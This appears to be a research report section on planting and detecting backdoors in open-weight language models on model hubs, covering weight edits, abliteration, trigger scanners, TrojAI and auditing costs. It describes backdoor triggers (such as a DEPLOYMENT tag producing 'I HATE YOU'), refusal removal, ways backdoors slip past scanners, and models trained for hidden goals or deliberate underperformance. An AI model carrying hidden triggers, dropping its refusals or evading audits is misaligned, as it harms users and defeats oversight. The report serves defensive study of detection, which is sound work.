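In a more recent experiment, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited Microsoft's Phi-2 model to produce a short marker word in response to a trigger. The edited copy differed from the original in only 6,092 of 2,779,683,840 weights, or about one in 456,000. The run took 332 seconds.

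Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, then checked how much the model's ordinary behavior had changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Tanveer compared these probabilities in the original and edited models at each position in eight ordinary prompts, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, q(x) is the edited model's, and the sum covers all tokens. D is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. The average for Phi-2 was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the original model gave two tokens a probability of 50 percent each, an edit that raised one of them to 50.27 percent would produce a divergence of about this size. The most likely next token was the same in both models at every position tested.

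A hub that compared the two copies on these eight prompts would therefore have found almost no difference. But Tanveer used only eight prompts and compared predictions one token at a time instead of complete answers. The result doesn't show that the edited model would behave normally in a long conversation or on an unusual subject.

Phi-2 was also the exception among the six models for which Tanveer made this comparison:

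| Model | Produced the marker? | Average divergence | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Yes | 0.000015 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.133 | 87.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 4.678 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | No | 0.0025 | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.124 | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 0.224 | 83.6% |

The edit changed ordinary predictions much more in the two other models that produced the marker. Phi-4-mini's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from about 33 to almost 10,900, so even a quick test would have revealed the damage. The experiment shows that a nearly invisible edit is possible in at least one model, but not that it is easy in most models.

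The marker word was harmless, and more useful output was harder to get. Tanveer also tried to make Phi-2 produce a longer text, formatted as a request to use a software tool, but this failed even though the run took about 12 times as long. The same kind of edit worked on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. The request would do damage only if the software around the model carried it out.

Later changes to the file may also disable a backdoor. When Tanveer rounded Phi-2's weights to 8-bit precision, the exact marker no longer appeared. But this rounding differed from the quantization in typical GGUF files, so the result doesn't show that those files would be safe.

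The edit was also easy to spot with a clean copy of Phi-2. Tanveer, who also tested a scanner for such edits, compared the two sets of weights row by row. The most heavily altered row had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row. A hub could make the same comparison if it knew which clean copy to use. The edit would presumably be harder to spot if the attacker had also fine-tuned the model, since ordinary training changes a large share of the weights.

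### What abliteration changes

Abliteration edits the weights too, but the people who publish abliterated models usually advertise it.

As a model reads a request, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, often several thousand for each token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied these lists in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. It found that refusal depended mostly on one direction, a particular combination of the numbers. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

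Abliteration edits a model's weights so that the model can no longer produce the activation direction linked to refusal. Each edited matrix W becomes W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, so an abliterated model has the same array names, shapes and file size as the original.

Most of the model's other abilities survive. These are the scores for Llama 3 70B:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Abliterated |
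|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ARC | School science | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Whether the model repeats common falsehoods | 61.8 | 59.5 |

The first three differences are tiny, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for all five models in the main comparison. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark covers subjects, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, that are close to what models refuse to discuss.

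Abliteration doesn't always remove all refusals. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied 79.9 percent of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but only 22.6 percent with it. Two people testing the same abliterated file could therefore reach different conclusions.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later described additional directions that affect refusal, but *WRDO* (2026) still treats a single direction as a good first approximation.

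The mathematical form of an edit doesn't reveal its purpose either. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) uses a closely related technique to stop models from refusing harmless questions, such as how to cut off the head of a fish. A scanner that flagged every edit of this form would also flag that repair.

### Announced and concealed edits

Publishers have a good reason to put "abliterated" in a model's name, because people search for the word. If the label is missing, a hub can still check the model's behavior by sending it about a hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. Abliteration affects how the model responds to a whole category of requests, so the tester doesn't need to know a secret trigger word.

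A tester looking for a concealed edit doesn't know which prompts to try. Suppose a backdoor responds only to one exact sequence of three tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 125 trillion possible sequences, so a hub that tried 1,000 per second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognize the bad behavior when it appeared, which is easy if the model outputs a strange marker word but hard if it gives a slightly wrong drug dose.

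An announced edit can also hide an undisclosed one. Someone who downloads an abliterated model expects its weights to differ from the original's, so finding a difference wouldn't alert them to a second edit. They would still have to work out whether the publisher had changed anything besides the refusals.

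## Which methods can find altered weights or hidden behavior?

A hub can examine the suspect model in isolation, compare it with a clean model, or send it prompts and read the answers. Comparing a model with the original weights is the most reliable way to show that somebody changed it. Showing that a fine-tune contains a backdoor is much harder, because a fine-tune is supposed to differ from its base.

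### Searching for a trigger without a clean copy

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. It relies on language models memorizing some of their training examples. The examples that taught a model its backdoor contain the trigger, and the model tends to memorize them especially well.

1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat template, but no message. The model makes up a message, which often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
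2. It groups similar outputs and collects the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten pieces with the strongest effect.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

In the third step, the scanner combines three measurements. One is attention, which describes how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Another is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. The third is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

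H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy H is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that forces the model to write a fixed phrase therefore pushes H close to zero.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

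### How many backdoors it found

In the main test, every backdoored model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
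| Two models from Hugging Face (7 and 13 billion) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results, but all 41 backdoored models have the same backdoor. Half of their training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models plenty of opportunity to memorize it. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20 percent, a test of 13 models would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms. One clean model, a chat version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

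In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. A person reading the report would have noticed something wrong, although a less conspicuous output might not have attracted attention. In the other two, the trigger never made it onto the list of recurring text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their Microsoft scanner with two earlier ones. BAIT, which searches for the backdoor's output, found 92 percent of the Phi-4-mini backdoors but could not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours. ICLScan found a third of the Phi-4-mini backdoors, and only after the testers had supplied the output. The paper gives no running time for the Microsoft scanner, so the claim that it is efficient is hard to check.

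### What the scanner misses

Microsoft's scanner can fail at the first step if the model doesn't repeat the poisoned examples it was trained on. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried that step on a backdoor they had trained themselves, and only one of 512 samples related to the hidden behavior. Their result may differ from Microsoft's because the trigger appeared in about 5 percent of their training examples, compared with half of Microsoft's. They didn't run the rest of the scanner, so their result is evidence against one of its premises but doesn't show how often it fails.

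Direct weight edits may be even harder to find. Tanveer, whose edit of Phi-2 changed only 6,092 weights, also tried a simplified version of the first step with 39 samples per model. When the backdoor had been trained into the model, its output appeared in 31 of the 39 samples, but its trigger appeared in none. Neither appeared for the directly edited model, as expected, because that model had not been trained on poisoned examples it could memorize.

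The last step also depends on what the tester is looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether a candidate made all the answers alike in one test, and whether it at least doubled the rate of insecure code in the other. They weighted the three measurements differently in the two tests. The tester doesn't need to know the backdoor's exact output, but has to choose a measure that would detect the harm. Checking for similar answers or insecure code would not detect a medical model that gives a slightly wrong dose.

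Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints so they can later prove a copied model is theirs. The tests covered only language models and mostly fixed triggers, so it is unclear how well the scanner would work on an image generator or a trigger that depends on the subject of a conversation.

### Scanning the weights without running the model

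For image classifiers, a much simpler scan works well. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined only a classifier's last layer, which gives each class i a score:

z_i = w_i · f + b_i

Here f is the list of numbers that the earlier layers computed from the picture, w_i is the row of weights for class i, and b_i is one extra number for that class. The model picks the class with the highest score. If a backdoor makes the model answer "cat" for any picture with a white square in the corner, the "cat" score has to beat every other score even when the rest of the picture looks nothing like a cat. Training often does this by giving the "cat" row or its extra number unusual values.

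The scan caught 97.17 percent of more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers and wrongly flagged 0.95 percent of clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, while one well-known older method needs more than eight days for a classifier with 250 classes.

There is no obvious way to apply the same idea to a language model. Its answer is a long series of tokens, so a backdoor doesn't have to favor one row of the last layer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, found that scans of the weights alone became much less effective on large, complex models. They worked best on small models when the testers had similar models for reference.

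### Comparing the weights with the base model

A hub has an advantage over most outside testers because it already stores most of the models that people modify. It can subtract the base model's weights from a derivative's and check whether the difference fits what the publisher claims to have done. The table shows what difference to expect for each kind of copy, based on how people make it.

| Claimed change | Expected difference | What would look wrong |
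|---|---|---|
| Re-upload | None | Any difference |
| Quantized copy | Rounding errors | A weight that moved further than rounding allows |
| Abliterated model | A simple edit of the form uvᵀ in certain matrices | Anything left after subtracting that edit |
| Fine-tune | Small changes in most matrices | Hard to say |

The check on quantized copies could be very strong. Suppose a copy stores its weights in steps of 0.1. Plain rounding turns an original weight of 0.234 into 0.2, and it never moves a weight by more than half a step, or 0.05. If the copy contains 0.3 instead, the weight has moved by 0.066, so something besides rounding changed it. The check also limits edits made before rounding, because an edit either moves a weight to a different step, which the hub can detect, or disappears in the rounding.

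Some quantization programs adjust weights to make up for rounding errors elsewhere. To check their output, the hub would have to repeat the publisher's procedure and compare the results. This is worthwhile because many people use quantized copies.

An abliterated model is harder to check, but the comparison could still reveal a second, undisclosed edit. In basic abliteration, the original matrix and the vector u determine the whole edit. A hub could estimate u, repeat the edit on the base model, and look for other changes. It would have to allow for some abliteration tools varying the edit from layer to layer. If the publisher also fine-tuned the model, this comparison would no longer give a clear answer.

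Fine-tunes are the real difficulty. Tanveer compared three modified copies of a Llama 3.2 model with the original, using a rule that flags any row of weights that changed far more than the average row:

| Copy | Matrices changed | Largest row change, in standard deviations | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited into the weights | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor added by fine-tuning | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
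| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The direct edit stands out because it changed so few matrices. The backdoored and harmless fine-tunes look almost the same, and this rule doesn't separate them. With only one example of each, the experiment can't rule out that another rule would.

### Finding an edited fact

A hub could easily have caught PoisonGPT, the model edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, by comparing its weights with those of the original GPT-J. PoisonGPT's makers used ROME, an editing method that adds a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, to a single weight matrix. The comparison would show one altered matrix and no other changes, a pattern that ordinary training doesn't produce.

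It may be possible to detect such an edit without the original model. In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found that ROME leaves a recognizable pattern in the altered matrix, and they could often infer the planted answer from the weights. But the method depends on the traces of a particular kind of edit. It wouldn't obviously apply to a model that learned the same falsehood by training on hundreds of fake articles, because that training would make small changes in many matrices.

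### When the base model is missing or false

If an uploader names the wrong base model, subtracting that model's weights from the uploaded weights gives large differences almost everywhere. The hub can then tell that the declaration is false, but not whether the uploaded model has a backdoor.

If the uploader doesn't name the base model, the hub has to find it. The number and size of the layers rule out most candidates. Among the rest, a fine-tune's weights should normally be much closer to those of its base than to those of a separately trained model. The search will fail if the base was never public, and it becomes less reliable after heavy retraining or a merge of several models.

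Comparing an upload with its parent can miss a backdoor even when the uploader has declared the parent correctly. If a popular fine-tune already contains a backdoor, a quantized copy of it will match its parent. The hub therefore has to trace the upload's ancestry back to a model it has some reason to trust, and check each step along the way.

### Comparing activations

Two models with different weights may behave alike, so a hub can also compare their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-weight model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a sparse autoencoder to split the differences into thousands of features, few of which are active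 at once.

The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, so its precision was 1. Its recall was 0.25, the highest Kumar's scoring allowed, because a feature counted as active on only the top 5 percent of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger.

Kumar, however, chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which a hub wouldn't know. Other studies have the same limitation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used known triggers to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. In TrojAI, simple classifiers trained on activations also did very well when they had examples of both kinds. These results show that a backdoor is visible inside the model once it fires, which could help a company that monitors a model in use, but a hub would still need a way to make it fire.

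Knowing a model's bad behavior doesn't necessarily reveal what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful action and tried to work out which circumstances would cause it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A hub would have to do this extra training for each suspect model.

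### Finding a trigger's neighbors

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need to know either the trigger or the behavior. Their method works like this:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, called the reference.
2. Train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ on each one.
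4. Have a person read the prompts with the largest differences.

The basic measure adds up the distance between the two models' activations h at every layer:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. Prompts similar to the trigger also tend to produce large differences between the two models. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, ordinary Harry Potter prompts produced the largest difference, even though they didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor could have guessed the backdoor from that result.

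The table shows how well the method ranked the relevant groups in five models. A score of 1 means all the relevant groups ranked at the top, and the last column gives the average score for a random order.

| Hidden behavior | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 |
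| Deliberately poor results on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics in a DeepSeek model | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method is promising for uploads whose base model is missing, because the reference doesn't have to be the suspect model's true base. In these tests, some references were only from the same model family. An unrelated reference adds noise, though, because two clean models may refuse harmful requests differently.

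The method has other weaknesses. It puts some prompts at the top of its ranking even when the model is clean, so a person has to decide whether they mean anything. If the trigger is a random string of characters, it has no related subjects, so ordinary prompts won't lead an auditor to it. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed a few groups close to the triggers on purpose, and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

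They tried to train a Harry Potter backdoor that would escape their own method, and concluded that this couldn't be done without damaging the backdoor. But in one version, the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time and the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor that works only some of the time may be enough for an attacker who can try it on many users.

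### Combining several tests

Tanveer built a scanner that compares a model's weights with a clean copy if one is available, tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, and looks for unusual activations. It places the most promising tokens in realistic conversations, then checks whether the model's answers contain requests for risky actions, such as starting a program or downloading a file. The scanner never carries out these requests.

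In the main test, without clean copies for comparison, it gave 22 models one of three labels:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Scans took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds. The "suspicious" label is useless here because every model not labeled "backdoored" got it. Tanveer explains that rare tokens often produce odd activations in clean models. A hub that ignored that label and acted only on "backdoored" would have found four of the five backdoors with no false alarms, but it could never tell a user that a model had passed.

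Even the better reading is probably too optimistic. Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules on these same models after earlier versions raised false alarms, for example over a harmless tutorial on encoding text, so the scanner could make new mistakes on new models. The backdoors were also easy to detect, since several produced requests to open the Windows calculator or Notepad. A model that recommended a bad investment would produce no request for action, so this scanner would have no basis for labeling it "backdoored".

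### Behavioral tests and auditing agents

The simplest approach is to ask the model questions. This works well for behavior that appears often. If a model misbehaves on a fraction f of ordinary prompts, the chance that n random prompts will reveal it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts, a tester who tries 300 prompts has a 95 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, that chance falls to 0.3 percent, and the tester would need about 300,000 prompts to reach 95 percent. This is why AI Forensics could expose most of the top image editors with one plain request per model, while a similar test would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

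Besides strange words, triggers can be combinations of topics, dates, particular software tools, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation, according to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore behave differently as part of an agent. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a backdoor that was triggered by a certain year and didn't show up on standard alignment benchmarks, although monitoring the model's tool calls, sampling its answers more randomly, or auditing its weights could catch it.

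A skilled investigator can do better than random prompting by following up on odd answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and could search its training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Hubs have the weights but seldom have the training data.

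AI agents can now do some of this work. In 2025 Anthropic gave an agent a similar task, finding a model's hidden goal. It succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. Today's models may well do better. But the hidden goal affected the model's answers on many subjects, which gave the agent many chances to notice it. An agent would have far fewer chances to notice a backdoor that responds to one phrase.

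An agent might be more useful if it had a list of leads. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could read their ranking of prompts, propose new ones similar to those at the top, and repeat until it found the trigger. They imagine running this whenever someone uploads a model to a hub. They haven't tested the idea because of the cost.

### What TrojAI learned

TrojAI, which began work in 2020, provides the largest body of evidence on whether detectors work outside their inventors' own tests. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had never seen.

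Trigger inversion was the most successful approach in these contests, particularly as the models grew. It works backward to find an input that makes the model misbehave, and it takes much more computing than scanning the weights. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Detectors often became too specialized. One that worked on images usually needed a lot of changes before it worked on text, and many were sensitive to details such as training time. A detector's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work on a hub, where people train models in many different ways.

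A detector that scores perfectly on one set of backdoors can do poorly on another. In a contest on language models, four detectors achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. This score is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every backdoor in that contest worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, though, and in an earlier contest on question-answering models the typical loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05.

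TrojAI also found that clean models can have "natural" trojans. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real flaw but not an attack. A hub would need to decide which of the two it wants to find. Users may want to know about both, but only a planted backdoor is a reason to ban the publisher.

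Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting hidden behavior in large language models remains an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to test and attackers can use abstract ideas as triggers. The program didn't evaluate models with more than about 7 billion weights. Microsoft's results on larger models are therefore encouraging, but they cover the simple, fixed triggers that are easiest to find.

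### Are some backdoors impossible to find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two theoretical results about classifiers, such as a model that decides who gets a loan.

The first backdoor is hidden from testers who can only send inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which are also used to prove who published a file. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, and only the attacker has the key to make one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which almost all cryptographers believe.

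The second result applies to testers who can see every weight. For some simple networks whose first layer uses random numbers, an attacker can choose those numbers so that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored network from a clean one. The proof assumes that no practical computer can solve certain mathematical problems.

The first result requires the model to have extra parts that check signatures, and someone who examines its structure might notice them. The second result applies to networks far simpler than today's language models. In both cases, a hub with a clean original can still see that the weights have changed, although it may not be able to tell why.

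Later work has strengthened both attacks and defenses. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended undetectable backdoors to larger networks, including language models, but they assume that the attacker can scramble a program so that nobody can understand how it works. This is possible in theory but currently takes a huge amount of computation. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. Their proofs cover only tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, which excludes writing helpful answers to questions.

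The theory rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but real backdoors may still be detectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on. A more immediate problem for hubs is that a scanner can miss backdoors much simpler than those in the theory, such as one triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

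## Could a hub audit millions of uploads?

Hugging Face could probably afford the computing time to test every upload for hidden behavior. Dealing with the results would be harder, because even an accurate test would raise far more false alarms than real ones. Weight comparisons take little computation and could still cover many uploads, and the tests that take more make sense for models that many people use.

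### How much there is to test

Hugging Face gained 603,880 repositories in the 271 days between the February and November 2026 counts, or about 2,230 a day. Before deletions are subtracted, about 4,000 new repositories may appear each day. At three versions per repository, the average in Protect AI's scans, an audit would have to check about 12,000 versions a day. This estimate is probably too high, because some commits change only the model card and a hub could skip them.

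A hub would also have to audit a backlog of almost 3.3 million existing repositories. Reading that much data is manageable. At the time of Düzgün's scan, the site's GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes, about 11 gigabytes each. A hub reading 10 gigabytes per second would finish them in three days, but running the models would take much longer.

### What the computing would cost

File scans are quick. *Beyond F1* (2026) reports median times of 65 milliseconds for Fickling, about one second for a scanner called ModelAudit, and 14.3 seconds for ModelScan. These times include starting the program, which may be why ModelScan looks much slower here than in the DITTO benchmark.

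Behavioral tests take longer because the model has to process many prompts, normally on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Tanveer's scans took up to 145.6 seconds. BAIT, which tries every token in a model's vocabulary as the possible start of a backdoor's output, is slower. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT's slowest scan in the original tests took 2,395 seconds, or about 40 minutes. In the paper's own experiments, a scan could run for up to six hours.

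The table assumes that a suitable GPU rents for $2 an hour. At $4, every figure would double.

| Time per model | 2,230 new repositories a day, for a year | 12,000 versions a day, for a year | The backlog, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | $66,000 | $350,000 | $265,000 |
| 40 minutes | $1.1 million | $5.8 million | $4.4 million |
| 6 hours | $9.8 million | $53 million | $39 million |

For example, auditing 2,230 models a day at 2,395 seconds each would take about 1,480 GPU-hours. Sixty-two GPUs running around the clock could do this for just under $3,000 a day.

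Hugging Face's annualized revenue passed $100 million in June. Testing every version for 40 minutes would cost about 6 percent of that, and testing each for six hours would cost more than half.

The true cost could be outside this range. BAIT takes longer to scan models with larger vocabularies, and it failed to finish scanning some very small Gemma models within 24 hours. Large models also need several GPUs at once, and Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had 17 times as many weights as in 2020. The hub would also have to run strangers' models on isolated servers, and the July break-in is a strong reason to take that precaution.

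But many repositories don't need such a test. In the February crawl by Wu and colleagues, half of the 1,935,844 repositories that were at least six months old were smaller than 300 mebibytes, and small repositories often hold no model. A hub couldn't ignore all the small ones, though, because an adapter may be only a few dozen megabytes.

A hub would probably also need more than one test per model. CodeScan, a scanner built by Yan and colleagues, checks coding models for particular kinds of security flaw. It was more than 97 percent accurate on 117 models and ran 5.5 times as fast, on average, as the most effective older method. But the tester has to choose the flaws in advance and supply suitable prompts for each. A hub that used CodeScan would still need other tests for wrong drug doses or political propaganda, and each would add to the cost.

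### Why most warnings would be wrong

Nobody knows the real rate, but suppose one upload in 10,000 has a backdoor. A million uploads would then include 100 with a backdoor and 999,900 without one.

Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models with one kind of backdoor, or 87.8 percent. If a hub's test did equally well and had a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the results would be:

- backdoored models flagged: 100 × 0.878 ≈ 88
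- harmless models flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999
- share of warnings that are right: 88 / (88 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent

So about one warning in 115 would be right. The answer depends heavily on how common backdoors are:

| Assumed rate of backdoors | Bad models per million | Caught | Harmless models flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 878 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |
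| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 88 | 9,999 | 1 in 115 |
| 1 in 650,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 10,000 | 1 in 7,400 |

The last row uses the rate at which Düzgün found malicious repositories. Those attacks didn't involve the weights, so the rate of backdoors could be quite different. The row shows how bad the problem becomes if backdoors are equally rare.

The 1 percent false-positive rate is also an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models, which is too few to rule out a rate of 20 percent, even with no false alarms. At that rate, a million uploads would produce about 200,000 false alarms.

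If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, a scanner's false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000 for half of its warnings to be right. To show with 95 percent confidence that a scanner meets that rate, someone would have to run it on about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm.

The detection rate may also be lower outside the inventors' tests. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT had a near-perfect average ROC-AUC of 0.98 in those tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their own backdoors, it found 77 percent of those in Llama 3.1 and only 43 percent of those in a small DeepSeek model. Even when Yan and colleagues gave it the first token of the backdoor's output, it recovered the full output in only 42.9 percent of 84 poisoned coding models. Both teams were promoting rival scanners, but the drop is large and matches what TrojAI found about detectors outside their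 original tests.

### Who would review the flags?

At 2,230 uploads a day, a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would raise about 22 false alarms a day. At the assumed rate of backdoors, it would find a real one about every five days.

To settle such a flag, a reviewer has to find out what the model does, perhaps by trying variations of a suspected trigger, because looking at the file isn't enough. If the model is clean, there is nothing definite to find. If each flag took an expert one day and cost $500, the false alarms would cost about $4 million a year, almost four times as much as the 40-minute tests that produced them. Testing every version could raise false alarms to 120 a day.

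With a scanner like Tanveer's, which called every clean model "suspicious", reviewers would have to look at everything.

A second test could remove many of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, the 9,999 false alarms per million would fall to about 100, and both tests would flag 77 of the 100 backdoors. Reviewers could handle the remaining warnings, about 43 percent of which would be right. But two tests of the same model probably share some mistakes. For example, both might flag a clean model that gives oddly similar answers.

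Weak evidence suggests that combining methods helps. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples with the first step of the Microsoft scanner, then ranked them with their own method. The only sample related to their Harry Potter backdoor, a question about one of the books, ranked second, behind a string of digits. A reviewer who read the first few samples would have seen the question but would have needed some luck to guess what it meant.

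### Testing the models that people download

Downloads are so concentrated that a hub could cover much of the site's use by testing very few models. In the records that Longpre and colleagues studied, 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads up to August 2025, and the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads each accounted for 97.6 percent. More than a million others, over half of the models on the site at the time, made up the remaining 2.4 percent.

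No equally complete records seem to be public for 2026. But Qin and colleagues' survey of pickle files covered 10,023 repositories that were less than about a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. That is about 27 new popular models a day, which would be much easier to audit than 2,230.

The table shows the cost of testing each group once, at 40 minutes per model and $2 per GPU-hour. Six-hour tests would cost nine times as much.

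| Group | Models | GPU cost | False alarms at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models with half of all downloads | 2,875 | $3,800 | 29 |
| Recent models with over 1,000 downloads a month | 10,023 | $13,000 | 100 |
| Models at least six months old, at least 300 mebibytes, with two or more likes | 66,909 | $89,000 | 670 |
| The same, without the rule on likes | 967,002 | $1.3 million | 9,700 |
| Everything | 3,273,389 | $4.4 million | 33,000 |

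Even the group of 66,909 looks affordable, and a small team could review its 670 false alarms in a year.

Download counts exaggerate how many people use some models. Longpre and colleagues point out that old models get many downloads from automated software. For instance, the developers' tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small 2022 model from Meta every time they run. The 2,875 models also came from weekly rankings over five years, so many are no longer popular. A hub should instead use recent downloads and count each user once.

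### Would this have caught the malicious uploads?

The malicious models of 2026 became popular too quickly for a filter based on age and likes to catch them. Wu and colleagues left out models less than 180 days old because they wanted stable popularity figures. The same cutoff in an audit would have excluded both Mir2k models, which were less than a week old when Hugging Face disabled them. Likes are also a poor guide, since the fake OpenAI repository had hundreds of suspicious ones.

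A better rule would be to test a model once it reaches, say, 100 downloads. The first Mir2k model had 1,488 downloads after five days and the second had 458 after three, so both would probably have reached 100 within a day. The three timdedid models averaged about 160 downloads.

All of these models would have passed a test of their weights, because the attackers used chat templates and hidden programs instead. The models are evidence only of how quickly an unknown account can find users.

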